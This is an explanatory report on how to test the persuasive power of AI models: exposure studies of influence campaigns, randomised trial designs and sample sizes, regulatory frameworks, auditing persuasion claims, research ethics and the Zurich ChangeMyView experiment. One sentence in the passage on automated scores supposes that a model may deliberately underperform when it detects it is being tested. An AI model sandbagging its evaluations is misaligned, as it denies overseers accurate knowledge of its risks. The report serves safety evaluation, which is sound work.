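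In OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, none of the five operations scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which measures on six points how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. A low score is good evidence that an operation had little influence, because posts can't persuade people they never reach. A high score would show that the posts spread, but not that they changed anyone's mind.

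Gregory Eady and colleagues studied exposure more directly in a 2023 paper on the Russian Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign during the 2016 American election. They linked people's answers in repeated surveys to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to the Russian accounts, so the average is a poor measure of a typical user's exposure. For example, if 10,000 people averaged 100 exposures each in that pattern, 100 of them would average 7,000 and the rest about 30.

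The exposure was concentrated among people who identified strongly as Republicans, and posts from American politicians and news media far outnumbered the Russian ones. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting. The study is much better evidence than a count of posts because it follows the same people over time. But exposure wasn't random, so differences between people who did and didn't see the Russian accounts could hide an effect or create a false one. The study also can't rule out influence on other platforms, or through journalists who repeated the posts.

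### Randomising who gets the message

An organisation that controls who gets a message can avoid this problem by randomising its release. The city could email the chatbot link to a random half of its residents now and to the rest after a survey. But if few people use the chatbot, the average effect is tiny. If 1% use it and move by eight points, the average effect is 0.08 points. Detecting that with 80% power would take about 690,000 people per group, even if they had also been asked about their support beforehand. Detecting the leaflet's 0.8-point effect would take about 6,900 per group.

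Randomising people after they have chosen to take part requires a far smaller sample. The city could email everyone the link, ask those who click how strongly they support the charge, and then randomly give them either the persuasive chatbot or one that discusses something neutral. Detecting an eight-point effect would then take only about 70 people per group, whom the city could recruit by emailing about 14,000 residents. The response rate would also show what share of residents would use the chatbot. This design measures the effect on people who would actually use it, provided that the neutral chat doesn't change their support and that similar people finish both chats.

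If residents discuss the charge with their neighbours, some of the effect will spread to people who never saw the message. Randomising whole neighbourhoods would capture some of this spread, but the number of neighbourhoods would then limit precision, just as the number of messages does in a test of a model.

Withholding propaganda is easier to justify than spreading it. A social media company could hide a suspected campaign's posts from a random group of users while it investigates, then survey those users and a random sample of the rest. Andrew Guess and colleagues, working with Meta, ran a similar experiment on ordinary content around the 2020 American election. They reported in 2023 that removing reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months greatly reduced the political news those people saw but did not detectably change their political attitudes.

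Once the company is sure that the posts are part of a campaign, leaving them up for half its users to complete the experiment is much harder to defend. It could instead remove them from everyone's feeds over a few days, choosing the order of users at random, but that may be too little time for opinions to differ between users who lose the posts early and those who lose them late. Hiding posts from individuals also can't measure the effect of anything that reaches both groups, such as a television report about the campaign's claims.

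## Judging a persuasion report before a model is released

The main rules on AI manipulation let a developer release a model without testing its persuasiveness on people. Article 5 of the AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people to decisions they would not otherwise have taken, if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely to. An experiment with a control group would show what people would otherwise have decided, but the Act doesn't require one.

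The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU AI Act. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, which covers strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour that targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The chapter lists human studies as one example of a suitable method, alongside others such as benchmarks and simulations. However, the main tests before release must be good enough to stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer probably couldn't show that for simulated readers without comparing them with real ones.

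Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an "exploratory" threshold for models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so add to the risk of severe harm. Google assesses each new frontier model before its first public release and sets an alert threshold slightly below the main one. Google can base the alert threshold on test results, expert judgement or other information, so a human trial is optional. The framework gives no figure for either threshold.

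Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a human trial with 610 British participants, similar to Akbulut and colleagues' policy studies but smaller. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor both beat the one-sided cards on most measures. The new model used manipulative cues more often, but its effects on people were not significantly different from the older model's, and Google relied mainly on those effects in deciding that the model was below the threshold. This is weak reassurance because the trial was too small to measure the difference precisely. The published figures allow for at most 421 people per model, and even with that many, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points for an action that half of people take.

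OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would instead rely on measures such as restrictions on political campaigning. The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set thresholds for weapons and AI research but not for persuasion. But both companies have signed the Code, and manipulation is among the risks its signatories must always consider, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares company frameworks with the Code. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities xAI assesses.

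### Five tests in order of cost

Cheap tests can find problems and help a developer decide what to test next, but they can't show that a model has little influence on people.

| Test | Decision it can support | Result that calls for the next test |
|---|---|---|
| Text screening | Correct outputs that break a rule or contain falsehoods | The model writes persuasive material, with or without its safeguards |
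| Validated automated scores | Choose which models, prompts and topics to test on people | The model outscores the last one tested on people, or no earlier model has had such a test |
| Randomised survey experiment | Judge whether the effect on opinion exceeds a limit set in advance | The interval includes effects above the limit, or people may use the model to prompt actions |
| Behavioural outcome | Restrict uses such as fundraising or petition drives | The extra actions would matter if many people used the model |
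| Field test | Set monitoring, restrict the model or withdraw it | None |

Text screening can also measure how often a model agrees to persuade. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics. In August 2025, the lowest attempt rate among four earlier models was about a quarter. A low rate is reassuring about the released model, but it doesn't show what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards.

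For automated scores, the developer should therefore also test a version with as few safeguards as possible. It should use several tests, because different tests rank different models as most persuasive, and it should report refusals separately. Five of the seven academic studies whose tests Dementaviciute and colleagues adapted don't mention refusals. A model might also deliberately underperform because it detects that it is being tested. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its assessment of weapons risks, and persuasion tests need a similar check.

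Before a survey experiment, the developer should decide how much extra influence would change its plans. Suppose it sets the limit at moving people two points further than the previous model did on the 100-point support scale. If answers vary as much as they did in the congestion-charge test, it needs about 1,110 people per group for 80% power to detect a difference that large. It would need three groups, one each for the new model, the old model and a neutral chat. They would cost about $8,000 in total at the $2.39 per conversation that Chen, Kalla and colleagues paid on Prolific.

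If the new model's effect is 0.8 points larger than the old one's, the interval runs from −0.6 to 2.2. The difference isn't significant, but the developer hasn't ruled out an increase above its limit, so it should test more people or restrict the model. If the effect is 0.3 points larger, the interval ends at 1.7, which is below the limit, so the model passes.

The developer can also give the same participants a chance to donate or sign a petition, which adds little to the cost of each session. This is worth doing even if the effect on opinion is small, because in the AI petition experiments there was little sign that the conversations that changed opinions most also produced the most signatures. But measuring a yes-or-no outcome can require more participants, so the developer may have to enlarge the trial.

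A developer usually can't run a field test until people are using the model, but it could run one during a limited release by giving the new version to a random half of the users who agree to take part. Velez and colleagues' field experiment took about three months, so a developer that required a similar test before every release would release models much less often.

### Auditing a claim of "30% more persuasive"

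Suppose a developer announces that "our model is 30% more persuasive than humans". Its experiment used messages about a congestion charge. Support averaged 50 in the control group, 52 among people who read human-written messages and 52.6 among those who read the model's. The effects are therefore 2.0 and 2.6 points:

2.6 ÷ 2.0 = 1.3

The 30% figure is correct, but it amounts to 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.02 standard deviations. The developer could just as accurately have said that average support was about 1% higher after the model's messages than after the human ones (52.6 ÷ 52).

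With 1,000 people per group and a question about the charge beforehand, the margin of error on the 0.6-point difference is about 1.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from −0.9 to 2.1 points. In relative terms, the model could be anywhere from about 35% less persuasive than the human writers to about 280% more persuasive. The developer would need about 12,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.6 points.

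Before accepting the claim, a reader needs seven facts.

| Fact | What to ask | How the answer could change the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Who were the human writers, and did they have similar limits on time and length? | In the British conversation experiments, AI's lead was 8.2 points over laypeople and 4.1 over coached debaters |
| Messages | How many were there, and who chose them? | With five from each side, the interval could widen to about −1.8 to 3.0 |
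| Audience | Who took part, and what did they think beforehand? | The lead may exist only among people who opposed the charge |
| Outcome | Did the developer measure ratings, opinions or actions, and when? | Higher ratings may not mean larger changes in opinion, and an immediate lead may fade |
| Interval | How uncertain is the difference between the two effects? | Each effect can be significant when the difference between them is not |
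| Exclusions | Did anyone leave or get removed after random assignment? | If the comparison uses only final answers, losing 14 of the model's 1,000 readers, with average support of 10, could create the whole lead |
| Refusals | How often did the model decline, and how did the developer count this? | If it declined 25% of requests and the 2.6 points omit them, its average effect is 1.95, slightly less than the humans' |

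The row on messages again assumes that the true effects of a writer's messages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The row on refusals assumes that a refusal changes nobody's opinion.

A credible claim would give more detail, for example: "In a randomised experiment with 36,900 American adults, 200 of our model's messages raised immediate support for a congestion charge by 2.6 points, and 200 by paid campaign writers raised it by 2.0. The difference was 0.6 points, with an interval from 0.1 to 1.1. We counted refusals as having no effect and excluded nobody after assignment." This would still be evidence only about congestion charges.

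### What researchers may do to participants

People have to consent to a persuasion test, but telling them everything beforehand can change the result, as the experiments with warnings showed. Researchers can compromise by warning people that they may see persuasive material, without revealing its subject or position. An ethics committee should decide whether this is enough for each study.

Researchers have to explain afterwards anything they hid from participants, which is called debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues gave participants a video and written explanation, then a compulsory quiz to check that they had understood. If a study has spread false claims, researchers should also give participants specific corrections and ask about the belief again to see whether the corrections worked, as Costello, Pelrine and colleagues did. They should also send the corrections to people who leave early,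 who may have read the false claims but missed the debriefing.

Researchers can't expose participants to some harms even with consent, so Akbulut and colleagues put only small bonus payments at stake. They argue that small harms are still worth measuring because they could add up to a large harm across society. But someone who risks a small bonus on a chatbot's advice might be much more careful with their savings, so such a test can't show how many people the model could ruin financially.

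### The Zurich experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on ChangeMyView without telling the forum's users or moderators. In some comments, the model posed as a trauma counsellor or as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some replies, another model guessed personal details such as the user's age, ethnicity and politics from their posting history. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent.

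The researchers told the moderators afterwards, and the moderators told the users in April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that the test would be realistic only if people didn't know about the AI, and that one of the researchers had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

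The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in 2024. It called this part of the project exceptionally challenging and gave the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The moderators complained that the researchers had later switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee. They also objected that users had come to the forum to talk with people and had never agreed to be experimented on. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong. The university warned the lead researcher but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal. The researchers then decided not to publish.

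The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on copies of ChangeMyView posts without involving the forum's users. This avoided deceiving them, but OpenAI had people rate how persuasive the replies were, so its test couldn't replace measuring whether opinions changed. The researchers were right that an announced test can produce a different result. However, Velez and colleagues' later experiment shows that researchers can hide an attempt to persuade from consenting participants who know they are using an AI. Some Reddit users might have agreed to receive undisclosed AI replies at some point over several months, although they would not have been typical users.

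Keeping the experiment secret also produced less knowledge than its defenders suggest. The researchers compared how often their accounts and the forum's ordinary commenters received "deltas", which users award for a changed view. The ordinary commenters chose which posts to answer, so a higher rate of deltas for the researchers' accounts could partly reflect which posts those accounts answered. The invented life stories also make it harder to tell how much the model's arguments contributed.

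### When new models arrive every month

Some developers that release a new model or version every month may object that human trials are too slow. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, which would take up the whole month. Google relied on its 610-person trial for its decision on Gemini 3 Pro, and Google DeepMind (2026) announced Akbulut and colleagues' much larger studies four months later.

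Much of that time can go into designing the study and recruiting people, but a developer needn't repeat all of that work for every model. It can recruit a standing panel, whose members agree in advance to take part in repeated tests and answer the background questions once. If each monthly trial uses 720 people and nobody takes part more than twice a year, the panel needs about 4,320 members. Regular participants may learn to recognise the chatbot's methods, so the developer should keep replacing some of them and check whether newcomers respond differently.

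The developer can also reuse control groups. In the congestion-charge test, adding controls from earlier months would enlarge the control group from 1,000 people to 5,000 and cut the margin of error from about 1.5 points to 1.1. But if support for the charge has risen by five points since then, the old controls will make the model look one point more persuasive than it is, because the usual adjustment for first answers removes only four of those five points (*c* in the regression is 0.8). The developer should therefore assign some new participants to a control group each time, and stop using the old data if the old and new controls differ.

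Companies can also save time by testing one model from a family and assuming that similar versions have similar effects. The Code lets a company do less testing, including outside testing, of a model that scores no higher than an already assessed one on brief tests of general ability and of the particular risk, and has no known differences that would materially raise that risk. Google repeats its full assessment only when a later version is materially more capable in ways that could undermine its earlier reasons for release.

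For persuasion, this is risky, because changes after the initial training seem to explain the 3.5-point gap between two versions of GPT-4o. General benchmarks could easily miss such a change, and the automated persuasion tests don't agree well enough to guarantee catching it. A trial with about 360 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.5-point difference, and its 720 conversations would cost about $1,700 at the Prolific price. A developer could run one this size, spread over many topics, whenever the later training changes substantially, and keep the larger trials for new model families.

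If even the small trial would cause a delay, the developer can start with a limited release and widen access once the results arrive. Google's framework describes harms from manipulation as slower to develop than some others, so this approach is more reasonable here than for a model that might help someone build a weapon. It would be harder to defend in the last weeks before an election.
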